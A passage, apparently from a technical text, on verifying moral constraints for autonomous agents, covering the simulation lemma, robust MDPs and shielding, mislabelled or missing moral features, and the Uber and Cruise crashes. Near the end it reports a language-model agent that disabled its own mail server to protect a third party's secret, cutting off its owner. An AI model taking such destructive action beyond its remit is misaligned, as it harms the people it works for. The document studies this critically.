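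Daca and colleagues call p_min a "light assumption" in many realistic settings. This is fair for their examples, because chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates and engineers can read the smallest probability off the source code of a modelled protocol. Nobody has a comparable source for how rarely a street fills with children. Suppose the school road's designers choose p_min = 0.05. After 59 passes without a sudden crowd, they can rule one out with 95 percent confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. But if the true probability is 0.01, there is a 55 percent chance that all 59 passes will be clean and the designers will delete a transition that exists. The 95 percent confidence depends on p_min being right, which the same survey cannot check.

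### How far off a penalty total can be

For a penalty limit, designers can translate an error in the probabilities into an error in the expected penalty. Suppose the state list and labels are right, and let P(s, a, s′) be the true probability of moving from model state s to s′ after action a. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If heavy traffic has a probability of 0.2 in the model and 0.3 in reality, the distance is 0.1. Assume that in every state, under the policy's action, the model's distribution over next states is within distance η of the true one, and that the total penalty on arriving in any state is between 0 and φmax.

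Imagine the modelled car and the real car setting out from the same state and running side by side for H steps.

- While the two are in the same state, one can pair their random moves so that they part with probability at most η at each step. By step t, they have parted with probability at most tη.
- If they have not parted, they incur the same penalty at step t. If they have, their penalties differ by at most φmax. The expected penalties at step t therefore differ by at most tηφmax.
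- Adding up steps 1 to H gives η · φmax · (1 + 2 + … + H).

So the calculated and true expected penalties differ by at most

η · φmax · H(H + 1)/2.

With η = 0.01, H = 20 and φmax = 1, the bound is 0.01 × 210 = 2.1. An error of one percentage point per step can therefore shift the expected total by about a tenth of its maximum of 20. To be sure of staying within a tolerance τ, the designers need a policy whose calculated penalty is at most τ − 2.1. No policy meets this condition if τ is 2, because its calculated penalty would have to be negative.

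Researchers call this kind of result the *simulation lemma*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual version overestimates the error because it counts further divergences after the model and the world have already diverged. The probability that they have diverged by step t is at most 1 − (1 − η)ᵗ, which never exceeds 1. In the example, this correction lowers the bound from 2.1 to about 1.97. The improvement is much larger on long trips. For 200 steps, the usual formula gives 201, which is useless because the total penalty cannot exceed 200, and the corrected one gives about 114.

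The corrected bound is the best possible without further information. Lobel and Parr prove this for rewards with a two-state example that adapts easily to penalties. In the model, a system always stays in a state with no penalty, but in the world it has a 0.01 probability at each step of moving permanently to a state with a penalty of 1 per step. Over 20 steps, the calculated penalty is 0 and the true expected penalty is 1.97.

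Many real errors do far less damage because the system recovers. For the car that crosses three roads at normal speed, a heavy-traffic probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2 raises the expected penalty from 3 to 4.5. Each road takes three steps in the model and the penalty is 5, so the simple formula gives 0.1 × 5 × 45 = 22.5, fifteen times the actual error of 1.5. The formula allows for one unexpected crowd putting the car on a different path for the rest of the trip, but here the car reaches the next junction either way and meets fresh traffic there. Where the errors occur also matters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the lemma by writing the gap as a sum of one-step errors along the paths that the system takes in the true environment, so a bad estimate for a road that the car almost never uses adds very little.

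Designers who learn the probabilities from data can also ask how much data they need to meet a penalty limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) compares two standards for the policy that a learning algorithm finally returns. If the policy may exceed the limit by a small ε, the number of practice runs needed grows in proportion to SAH³/ε², leaving out logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps per run. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number grows in proportion to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the distance between the limit and the lowest expected penalty any policy can achieve. For 20 steps and ζ = 2, the stricter standard requires roughly H²/ζ² = 100 times as much data, ignoring constants. The requirement grows without bound as ζ approaches zero, so this method can't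 certify compliance when even the most careful policy only just meets the limit.

To meet the stricter standard, Liu and colleagues give the planner a tighter limit than the real one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) used the same technique earlier for a learner that can sample any state and action at will.

### Why optimisation makes errors worse

The error bound holds for any policy, but a planner looks for the fastest permitted one, and this search tends to find policies for which the model's errors matter.

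The best permitted policy is usually close to the limit. If driving at normal speed in heavy traffic saves time but adds penalty points, a planner that maximises speed will accumulate as many points as it is allowed. The policy that crosses three roads at normal speed uses the whole tolerance of 3, so it has no margin for error in the traffic probabilities.

The other reason is selection. Suppose a planner can choose among 20 routes, all with a true expected penalty of 1.1, and the tolerance is 1, so no route is permissible. The designers' estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any one route then has a 16 percent chance of an estimate below 1, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 97 percent. The planner will almost always find a route that passes the check only because its estimate is too low.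 *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general effect in decision analysis: someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

The same effect can occur with a ban. Suppose 20 streets past schools each have a 0.01 chance of a sudden crowd, but a survey has recorded crowds on only 19 of them. Under the resulting model, the ban requires low speed on those 19 streets and permits normal speed on the twentieth. A planner that minimizes travel time then sends its trips down the twentieth street, where the model is wrong.

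Experiments with learned simulators, or *world models*, give some support to this argument. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists as a known risk that planners amplify model errors by choosing the actions with the best predicted outcomes. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards in a navigation task. Every planner overestimated its reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 points with a planning horizon of 10 and by 2.41 to 2.56 with a horizon of 30. However, the paper attributes this general overestimation to the way it trained the value estimates, and it found no evidence that its combined gradient-and-sampling planner exploited model errors more than sampling alone. The test measured rewards, so it is only indirect evidence about underestimated harm.

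*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) deals with harm directly by adding an extra cost based on the agent's memory of hazards. This reduces underestimation and improves compliance with the cost limit. When a fixed surcharge was used instead, a surcharge of 5 led to more violations than one of 3. A larger margin is therefore not always safer if it doesn't account for where the estimates are wrong.

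### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP builds the uncertainty into the model. Instead of one distribution over next states, each state s and action a has a set 𝒫(s, a) of distributions, and a guarantee must hold for every member. One can picture a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary then chooses the probabilities from the sets. The worst-case expected penalty from a state s is

J(s) = max Σ q(s′) · [ p(s′) + J(s′) ], where the maximum is over all q in 𝒫(s, π(s)).

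This formula replaces the fixed T in the 2021 formula for duties with a q chosen by an adversary. A policy satisfies the limit robustly if this worst-case penalty, averaged over starting states, is at most τ.

The formula lets the adversary choose separately for every state and action, a property called *rectangularity*. Without some form of it, the calculation becomes intractable in general. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, and *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that only rectangular sets allow the usual state-by-state solution. (These include a looser version in which the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another.)

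Rectangularity can make the worst case unrealistically bad. Suppose the probability of heavy traffic on each of three roads is between 0.1 and 0.3, but the designers know that it can be above 0.1 on only one of them, because the town has only one festival. With a penalty of 5, the expected penalty for driving at normal speed on all three is then at most 5 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5, which is within a tolerance of 3. A rectangular model leaves out this constraint, so its worst case has a probability of 0.3 on all three roads and an expected penalty of 4.5. The textbook *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers alternatives such as "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how often the adversary can depart from the expected probabilities.

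Robust MDPs do not solve the zero-probability problem for bans. If an action's uncertainty set includes any distribution that gives a forbidden state a positive probability, the action breaks the ban in the worst case. Intervals estimated from data alone always include such distributions, so designers still need p_min or some other reason to exclude the transition.

### Robust shielding, step by step

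Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a robust MDP to build a shield when nobody knows the true probabilities. Their rules have the form "the probability of ever violating this requirement is at most p". For the school road, one such rule would let the car enter heavy-normal on at most 1 percent of trips. In this example, the only unknown is the probability of a sudden crowd.

In sampling, a simulator generates many next states for each pair of state and action, and the method counts the outcomes. For example, traffic might become heavy in 10 of 1,000 simulated passes at normal speed in light traffic.

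The method turns each count into a *Clopper–Pearson interval*. The upper end is the probability at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5 percent chance of occurring, and the lower end is the probability at which a count this high or higher would. For 10 out of 1,000, the interval is from 0.005 to 0.018. Meggendorfer and colleagues compared several ways of calculating intervals and found that this one is especially narrow for probabilities near 0 or 1, which is useful for rare harms. After 300 trials without the harm, its upper end is 0.012, compared with 0.078 for Hoeffding's inequality, previously the standard choice in this field.

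These figures are for one transition at 95 percent confidence. For 95 percent confidence in all the intervals at once, the method divides the 5 percent chance of error among them. A model with eight states and four actions has up to 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 transitions, so each interval is allowed only about a 0.0002 chance of error, which makes every interval wider. For simplicity, the example uses the interval for a single transition.

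For each state, the method calculates an upper bound β on the probability of a violation, assuming the agent acts as safely as it can and the adversary picks the worst transition probabilities. In heavy-normal, β is 1. In light-normal, where the car can only keep cruising, it is 0.018. In light, it is 0 because the car can still choose low speed. The method can build a shield only if β at the starting state is at most the permitted 0.01, and here it is 0.

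The shield tracks a violation budget, which is the probability of violation the agent may still use. At each step, the agent proposes an action, or a random mixture of actions, and assigns each possible next state a budget of at least that state's β. The shield accepts the proposal only if the expected next budget, under the worst-case transition probabilities, is no more than the current one. The car starts with a budget of 0.01. It will drive slowly in heavy traffic, which requires no budget, so it can assign 0.0125 to light traffic, since 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.01. Driving at normal speed in light traffic requires 0.018, so the car can do it only as part of a random mixture, on about 68 percent of the trips where it meets light traffic.

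If the shield had used the point estimate of 0.01 instead of the interval, it would have allowed normal speed every time. If the true probability were 0.015, the car would then have entered heavy-normal on 1.2 percent of trips and broken the rule. Ten times as much data with the same proportion of crowds would narrow the interval to between 0.008 and 0.0122. The whole interval would then be below the budget of 0.0125, so the robust shield would also allow normal speed every time.

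Assigning budgets in advance also avoids a problem that Heck and colleagues found with shields that have information only about the current branch. In their example with two equally likely states, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the first state and 0 to the second before the random transition to one of them. The shield can then allow the bad action in the first state and block it in the second.

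Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound if the true probabilities lie within the learned sets, meaning that every policy it accepts satisfies the rule in the true MDP. This holds because the true probabilities are then one of the adversary's options, and the budgets are sufficient for the worst option. They also prove that the shield always leaves the agent an acceptable next step, and they bound how much less reward the agent gets with the shield than under the best safe policy.

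The 95 percent confidence applies to the sets, and so to the guarantee as a whole, not to the share of trips that are free of violations. In the other 5 percent of cases, an unlucky sample produces at least one interval that misses the true value, and the theorem gives no guarantee for any trip.

### What the experiments show

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments, with two variants of each.

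| Environment | Requirement | Minimum probability of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download action at most 50 times | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, alternative | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 |
| Gridworld with bombs | Never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 |
| Gridworld, second rule | After a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay for one more | 0.99 |
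| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
| Pacman, slippery | Never meet the ghost, although one move in ten goes astray | 0.5 |

The experiments compared four shields. One had the true probabilities, and one treated point estimates from samples as if they were true. The other two were robust, one with a known list of possible transitions and the other with only an assumed p_min. The learned models used 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair, and the robust ones had an overall confidence of 95 percent. The results are averages over three random seeds.

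The shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required probability when the number of samples was small or moderate. Both kinds of robust shield met the required probability wherever the researchers could build them, but with little data they were so restrictive that they reduced rewards. As samples increased, their rewards approached those of the shield built on the true probabilities. The version that relied on p_min also needed a minimum number of samples to establish which transitions exist.

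The point-estimate shields' failures are more informative than the robust shields' successes, because the researchers measured compliance on only 15 episodes at a time. A test that small can reveal a large shortfall but can't confirm that a shield meets a strict standard. By the rule of three, even 45 episodes without a violation, 15 for each seed, would only show that violations occur in less than about 6 percent of episodes. The second gridworld rule allows 1 percent, so confidence that the robust shields meet it has to come from the theorem.

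### What robust shielding still assumes

Robust shielding works without knowing the exact probabilities, but its samples must reflect the real system. In the experiments, the researchers drew samples from a simulator of the same system on which they then tested the shield. If a simulator of a school road generates too few crowds, 20,000 samples per pair will produce a narrow interval around the wrong probability.

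Replacing the simulator with real trips is difficult because the method needs samples of dangerous actions too. A car would have to accelerate in heavy traffic many times, for example, to provide them. The method also needs a lot of data, since even the gridworld, with only 225 states and five actions, takes 22.5 million samples at 20,000 per state-action pair. Using records from ordinary driving avoids the danger, but those records cover only the situations that the car's own policy leads it into, and its sensors may have misread some of them.

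The guarantee also assumes that the true probabilities stay within the sets. They can vary from step to step, because the adversary may choose different probabilities from the sets each time. But suppose the designers have learned an interval of 0.008 to 0.0122 for the probability of a sudden crowd, and the school then doubles its intake, which raises the true probability to 0.02. The interval no longer contains the true value, and more data from before the change would narrow the interval without correcting it.

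The model's states also have to be right. If they leave out the time of day, a large sample only gives a narrow interval around the average risk. Suppose all the sudden crowds come at the end of the school day, when a fifth of passes happen. A parent whose car makes the trip only at that time faces five times the average risk.

Finally, the method takes the labels as given. Even with a perfect record of how often light traffic turns heavy, the car would still be allowed to pass the twelve toddlers at normal speed.

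## When moral features are missing or mislabelled

An agent can get the moral facts of a situation wrong in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

- *Shared state.* The model represents two morally different situations as one state, so no label can be right for both. The designers have to add a state factor.
- *Wrong label.* The model distinguishes the situations, but the designers have marked one of them wrongly, often because they used a rough proxy for what matters. They have to change the label.
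- *Misperception.* The states and labels are right, but the sensors report the wrong state. The designers have to improve perception.

### One label for two situations

On the school road, a car in the state light-normal may be passing twelve toddlers, which should be forbidden, or twelve adults, which should be permitted. Either label for the state is therefore wrong in one of these cases. The same is true of any class that contains both a forbidden world state and a permitted one, because the whole class gets a single label. If all the world states in a class have the same moral status, the designers can give the model state that status. A correct labelling therefore exists exactly when no class contains both forbidden and permitted world states.

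Better planning or more feedback can't solve this problem. The planner, the shield and the proof all receive only "light-normal". If a supervisor objects when the car passes toddlers and approves when it passes adults, the car receives contradictory feedback about what its model treats as the same state.

Penalties reduce the problem but don't remove it. If passing toddlers at normal speed deserves a penalty of 10 and passing adults deserves 0, any single penalty for both is wrong by at least 5 for one of them. The designers can still get the average right. If toddlers are present on 5 percent of passes in light traffic, a penalty of 0.5 gives the correct expected total, but the car still drives past every group of toddlers at normal speed. The average also becomes wrong if the owner starts using the car mainly at nursery pick-up time, when toddlers are present on 40 percent of passes, because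 the true expected penalty per pass rises to 4 while the calculated one stays at 0.5.

The car that ignores wildlife, from the ethics statement by Svegliato and colleagues, has the same problem because its model treats an empty road and a road with deer on it as the same state. Disclosing this limitation in the user manual, as they propose, can help without changing the model. If the owner keeps the car off forest roads at dusk, the remaining situations in light-normal contain no deer, so the label "permitted" is right for all of them. But the manual can only list omissions that the designers know about, and the owner has to remember them.

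### Side effects of incomplete models

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, survey what happens when a model omits something people care about. They define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the agent's intended ones. In one example, engineers have carefully tested a self-driving car for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, but it drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. This is the best policy under a model that counts only travel time.

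They give three reasons why designers miss such effects: side effects are hard to foresee, systems may be used in different places from where they were tested, and people differ in what they mind. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, apparently mistaking it for dust. The problem emerged only after the manufacturer began selling the machines in Asia.

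Their classification uses seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, whether the effect is certain or probabilistic, whether the agent can observe it, and whether it stops the agent from finishing its task. The last two help to explain why a moral check can miss the problem. An agent can observe an effect without recognising it as bad. A robot that scratches a wall while pushing a box may register the scratch but have no information that anyone objects to it, which is a labelling problem. If the robot's model doesn't represent scratches, a scratched wall and an unscratched one share the same state. Effects that don't interfere with the task are hard to find at design time, because the robot still delivers the box and passes any test that only checks delivery.

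The survey also compares remedies. Most of them need the missing feature to be in the agent's state already.

| Remedy | How it works | Must the state contain the missing feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned penalties | People report side effects, and the agent adds a penalty to its model and plans again | No, but without it the penalty applies to every situation that shares the state |
| Locked features | The agent leaves a feature of its surroundings unchanged until a person permits the change | Yes |
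| Distance from a baseline | The agent pays for moving its surroundings away from a reference state, such as the starting state | Yes |
| Preserved abilities | The agent pays for changes in its ability to pursue other goals, or earns a reward for keeping future tasks possible | Yes |
| Changed surroundings | A person rearranges the environment so that the side effect is less likely | No |

An example of the last remedy is for someone to roll up a rug before the robot pushes a box across the room. This remedy suits a home better than a city because it requires a person who knows about the side effect and can change the environment.

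The method of learned penalties also reverses the priorities of the 2021 definition, which puts the moral principle before the task. The method first sets a limit on how much task performance the agent may give up, then reduces side effects as far as that limit permits. If avoiding the harm would require giving up more than that, the agent causes the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore say that the method does not suit safety-critical effects.

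Eight of the ten methods compared in the survey assume that a side effect always follows when its preconditions hold. A missing feature can break this assumption. Passing toddlers at normal speed is always wrong, but a car that can't tell toddlers from adults represents both cases as the same state, so the same action in that state is sometimes wrong and sometimes fine. When the survey appeared, researchers had tested methods of this kind mainly on toy problems. The survey team set up a public collection of real incidents to provide more realistic test problems.

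### A wrong label on the right state

The simulated city in the 2021 paper contains a wrong label. "Low speed" is a proxy for "slow enough to be safe near people", but it is defined as 10 miles per hour below the limit, which is safe near people only on city streets. Even the longer of the two forbidden lists permits low speed in heavy pedestrian traffic on any road, so a compliant car may drive past a crowd at 35 miles per hour on a county road and at 65 on a highway.

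The paper presents its frameworks as simplified examples, and this one is easy to correct. The state already records the type of road, so the designers can also forbid states with low speed in heavy traffic on county roads and highways without changing the model. The planner would then have to find routes that avoid those states, and if it could not, the system would be unrealizable.

A reviewer can find this kind of mistake by reading a list of every combination of road type, traffic level and speed. Three road types, two traffic levels and three speeds make eighteen combinations, and a reviewer who sees each speed in miles per hour would probably object to driving at 65 beside a crowd. The list would not reveal the missing deer, because no entry mentions them.

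Nobody can read every entry in a larger model. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe one response, in which the agent treats the designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than a complete statement of it. The agent then infers the intended reward and can allow for the written one being a poor guide in a new setting. They report that the method does not scale to large and complex problems.

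### What happens to labels when the categories change

Designers who discover a missing feature may replace the model with a more detailed one. The old labels then refer to states that the new model does not contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is the set of states and entities in its model, and its goal is a function U that gives each state a value. If U is defined on the old states, it gives no value to the new ones until someone translates it. In de Blanc's example, an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the motion of atoms. If a quantum model with no basic category of atoms replaces the old one, it is no longer clear what the goal refers to.

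The proposed solution is a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is the average of the old values under that distribution. To find φ, the method also constructs a second map from the old model to the new one, and chooses both maps so that each model can stand in for the other as closely as possible. If one translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there and translates the result back, the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts. The predicted observations should also agree. A search program adjusts both maps to minimise the total mismatch. The method is an approximate form of bisimulation.

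De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent models the corridor as having four positions. Its goal is to stand at the right-hand end, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor turns out to have five positions. The method matched the two ends correctly, so the translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end. It matched the new second position to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle position to each of the old inner positions with a probability of about one half.

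A prohibition translates less well than this goal. If the old second position was forbidden because someone sleeps there, then after translation the new second position is forbidden with probability 1, the new middle one with probability 0.503 and the new fourth one with probability 0. But a position must be either forbidden or allowed. If the designers forbid every position with a positive probability, the agent can't walk from one end to the other, though it couldn't before either. If they forbid only the second position, they are guessing, because the map contains no information about where the sleeper is. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the two models' structure, meaning how states lead to one another and what the agent observes in them.

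For the same reason, adding detail to the model does not by itself fix a shared state. Suppose the designers split light-normal into one state with toddlers and one without, and the car moves the same way in both. A map that sends both new states back to light-normal gives them both the old label, "permitted". The new model can label the two states differently, but a person still has to supply the right label.

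De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The search also found several different solutions for the corridor, and the reported one is the best of ten runs. De Blanc considers avoiding the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since these stay the same when the model changes. The objection is that designers care about the surroundings, and sensor readings are only a proxy for them. For the school-road car, the ban would become "never drive at normal speed while the camera registers heavy traffic", and a car whose camera was blinded would comply even while driving at normal speed through heavy traffic.

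### When perception picks the wrong state

Even a camera that usually works can hide violations. Suppose the original school-road car, whose only forbidden state is heavy-normal, has a camera that registers heavy traffic as light 10 percent of the time. Traffic is heavy on 20 percent of trips, so on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent of trips the car accelerates to normal speed in heavy traffic. The log for each of those trips shows light traffic and then normal speed, which is permitted. An auditor who checks the log against the forbidden list will therefore find no violations, however many trips it covers.

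The log does contain one indirect clue, because it shows heavy traffic on 18 percent of trips instead of 20. An auditor with an independent traffic count could notice the gap after about 1,600 trips, when it amounts to two standard errors. But if the designers used the same camera to estimate the traffic, their model also uses 18 percent and matches the log. Errors in the opposite direction can hide the gap too. If the camera also registers light traffic as heavy 2.5 percent of the time, the logged share returns to 20 percent.

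A shield that receives its state from this camera allows normal speed on the same trips. Adding state factors would not help either, because "heavy" is already on the list and correctly labelled. About 2.4 percent of the trips logged as light are really heavy (0.02 ÷ 0.82), and an agent that tracks its own uncertainty could take this into account.

### What 750 correct test cases establish

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, a software layer that makes a robot follow social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules while it operates. The paper tests it in a scenario where a care robot helps people with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. The test deliberately leaves out perception. The robot's nine rules have the form "if this condition holds, do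 that, unless another condition holds". For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat now, unless their glucose is low, in which case it gives them an approved snack and informs a nurse.

The evaluation used 750 test cases, generated by assigning random values to the conditions in the rules. A test program passed these values to the software in place of sensor readings, and the software returned the actions the robot had to perform. All 750 responses matched the expected ones, and the average delay was 76 milliseconds. The test ran on a small wheeled robot instead of a care robot, partly to keep the robot's own perception from influencing the simulated conditions.

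The result is good evidence that the team translated the rules into code correctly. By the rule of three, 750 successes put the error rate below about 0.4 percent for conditions drawn at random in this way. Translation mistakes are a real risk and worth eliminating.

The test could not detect errors in the input. A glucose sensor that missed one low reading in ten could report a normal level for a patient whose glucose was dangerously low. If that patient asked for food, the robot would refuse and explain the diet. The software would still score 750 out of 750 because it applied the rule correctly to the reading it received. The team also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot, which shows that the parts can work together but not how often the robot misjudges a patient's condition.

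The test also could not detect a bad rule, because the expected responses came from the rules themselves. Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do. If they also have physical problems from the exercise, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do. So if a patient stops early because of pain and the robot has not yet encouraged them, it encourages them, and this passes the test. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions. They say the robot's main programming should deal with severe physical problems, so the rule is safe only if that programming exists and works.

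To look for missing rules, the team interviewed four academics who had published on rules of this type. One proposed a rule that wasn't on the list, for patients who complain of being tired during exercise. So expert review can find missing features, but it can't show that none remain. The team names an incomplete set of rules as a threat to its results. Patients and nurses might notice different gaps than computer scientists do.

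### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own self-driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
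| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

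The sensors detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of that type of object, which for vehicles and bicycles is generally to follow their lane. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software alternated between predicting that she would stand still and predicting that she would travel along the lane beside it. The earlier measurements contained the information needed to predict her path, but they were no longer part of the state the software used for prediction.

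The software misclassified the pedestrian, and it also poorly represented people who cross between crosswalks. It gave pedestrians no explicit goal when they were away from a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. A brief correct classification might therefore not have been enough.

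Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the car's own record showed nothing in its path. A proof that the car always responds to objects it predicts will be in its path would not have helped during that time. The delay in the final second had a different cause. When the software recognised an emergency, it waited one second before braking in case of a false alarm, and it did not brake hard if a collision had become unavoidable. The designers relied on the human operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to her distraction.

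Uber then changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a crash less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised system would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim, and it concerns the crash that led to the changes. Even if it is right, it doesn't show how the revised system would handle other objects that don't fit its categories well.

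### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) sent California's utilities regulator an analysis of the incident by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

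The car moved off again because the software classified the impact as a side collision. The software located impacts using tracking data from just before they happened. At that moment the relevant laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. If it had registered a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop. For the side collision it registered, its instructions were to pull over to the outermost lane to get the car out of traffic, a reasonable rule that did not apply to what had actually happened.

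The car's digital map also contributed by mislabelling the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where the rule would have let it stay, but because of the wrong label the software did not accept the location as a stopping place.

The model was also incomplete. Before the Nissan hit the woman, the driverless car was tracking both accurately, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the planning software compared each path only with the car's own route and did not account for what would follow if the two collided. According to Exponent, the failure to anticipate that the woman might enter the car's lane contributed to the first impact. Exponent adds that the car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a human driver probably could not have avoided her either.

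As a precaution, the car's collision rules treat every object that is not a vehicle as a person, so the software's intermittent classification of the woman in the last seconds before the impact did not affect what the car did afterwards. However, the designers had not allowed for doubt about where the car had hit her. The possible impact locations were front, rear, left and right, none of which describes a person under the car.

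The software briefly detected the woman's legs while she was under the car but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. This check worked because it did not rely on the tracking data that had misplaced her. Monitors with separate sensors are used for the same reason. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have known that there had been some impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

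Cruise hired Exponent and supplied the data, so the analysis is not fully independent, but its conclusions are unflattering to the company. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. A test of whether each component followed its specification could therefore have missed the problem.

### Whether language models notice moral features

An agent built on a language model has no handwritten list of state factors that a reviewer could check for omissions. Researchers have to observe its behaviour to find out whether it takes account of a moral feature.

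*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent whose plan left out an important consequence. The agent was keeping a secret for someone other than its owner. To protect the secret, it disabled its own mail server, so its owner could no longer use the server either. It could instead have asked the other person to change their password. The paper compares the incident to the *frame problem* in early artificial intelligence, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action changes and everything it leaves alone.

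According to the paper, the agent failed to realise what the deletion would do to its owner, which would mean its reasoning left out a moral feature. The behaviour is also compatible with the agent having considered the owner's loss but given it too little weight relative to the secret. The paper itself notes that the agent faced a conflict between obeying its owner and protecting the other person's secret. A single incident can't settle which explanation is right.

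*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) contains 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments, each built around a conflict between values. It scores the whole course of an agent's actions, not only its final answer. It also gave four widely used models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and the models' priorities differed strikingly between the two formats. A questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do as an agent. But a score for which value an agent favours in a conflict does not by itself show whether the agent would notice that value in a routine task.

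Based on the shared-state argument, researchers could test whether an agent notices moral features by writing pairs of ordinary tasks that differ only in one morally relevant detail, which the instructions never mention. For example, the agent might have to delete a folder that contains old drafts in one version and the only copy of a colleague's work in the other. If the agent behaves the same way in both versions, it is treating two morally different situations as one. The researchers could then ask it whether the deletion would harm anyone. If it identifies the colleague's loss only when asked, it learned the relevant knowledge in training but did not use it unprompted.

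## When the agent cannot see the state it is in

An agent with unreliable sensors can assign a probability to every state it might be in, instead of treating one reading as fact. Its designers then have to decide how a prohibition applies when, for example, a self-driving car assigns a 97 percent probability to traffic being light. Some versions of the rule let the car drive at normal speed and others don't. Most protect people only if the car's probabilities are right.

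### Belief states and the Bayes update

The usual model for this situation is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It extends an MDP with a set of observations and an *observation model* Z, where Z(o | s) is the probability that the sensors report o in state s. Because the agent never receives the state itself, it keeps a *belief state* b, which gives the probability b(s) of being in each state s, and uses b to choose its actions.

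After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / N, summing over all states s.

The sum is the probability of having arrived in s′, before the agent takes the observation into account. Multiplying by Z gives more weight to the states in which that observation is likely. Dividing by N, the total of these products over all s′, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

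On the school road, the car's model gives heavy traffic a probability of 0.2. Its camera reports "light" with probability 0.95 in light traffic and 0.10 in heavy traffic. After a "light" reading,

b(heavy) = (0.10 × 0.2) / (0.10 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 0.026.

After a "heavy" reading, the figure is 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82. After two "light" readings in a row, it is about 0.003, but only if the camera's errors are independent. If low sun blinds the camera, both readings are likely to be wrong, so the model needs a state factor for low sun.

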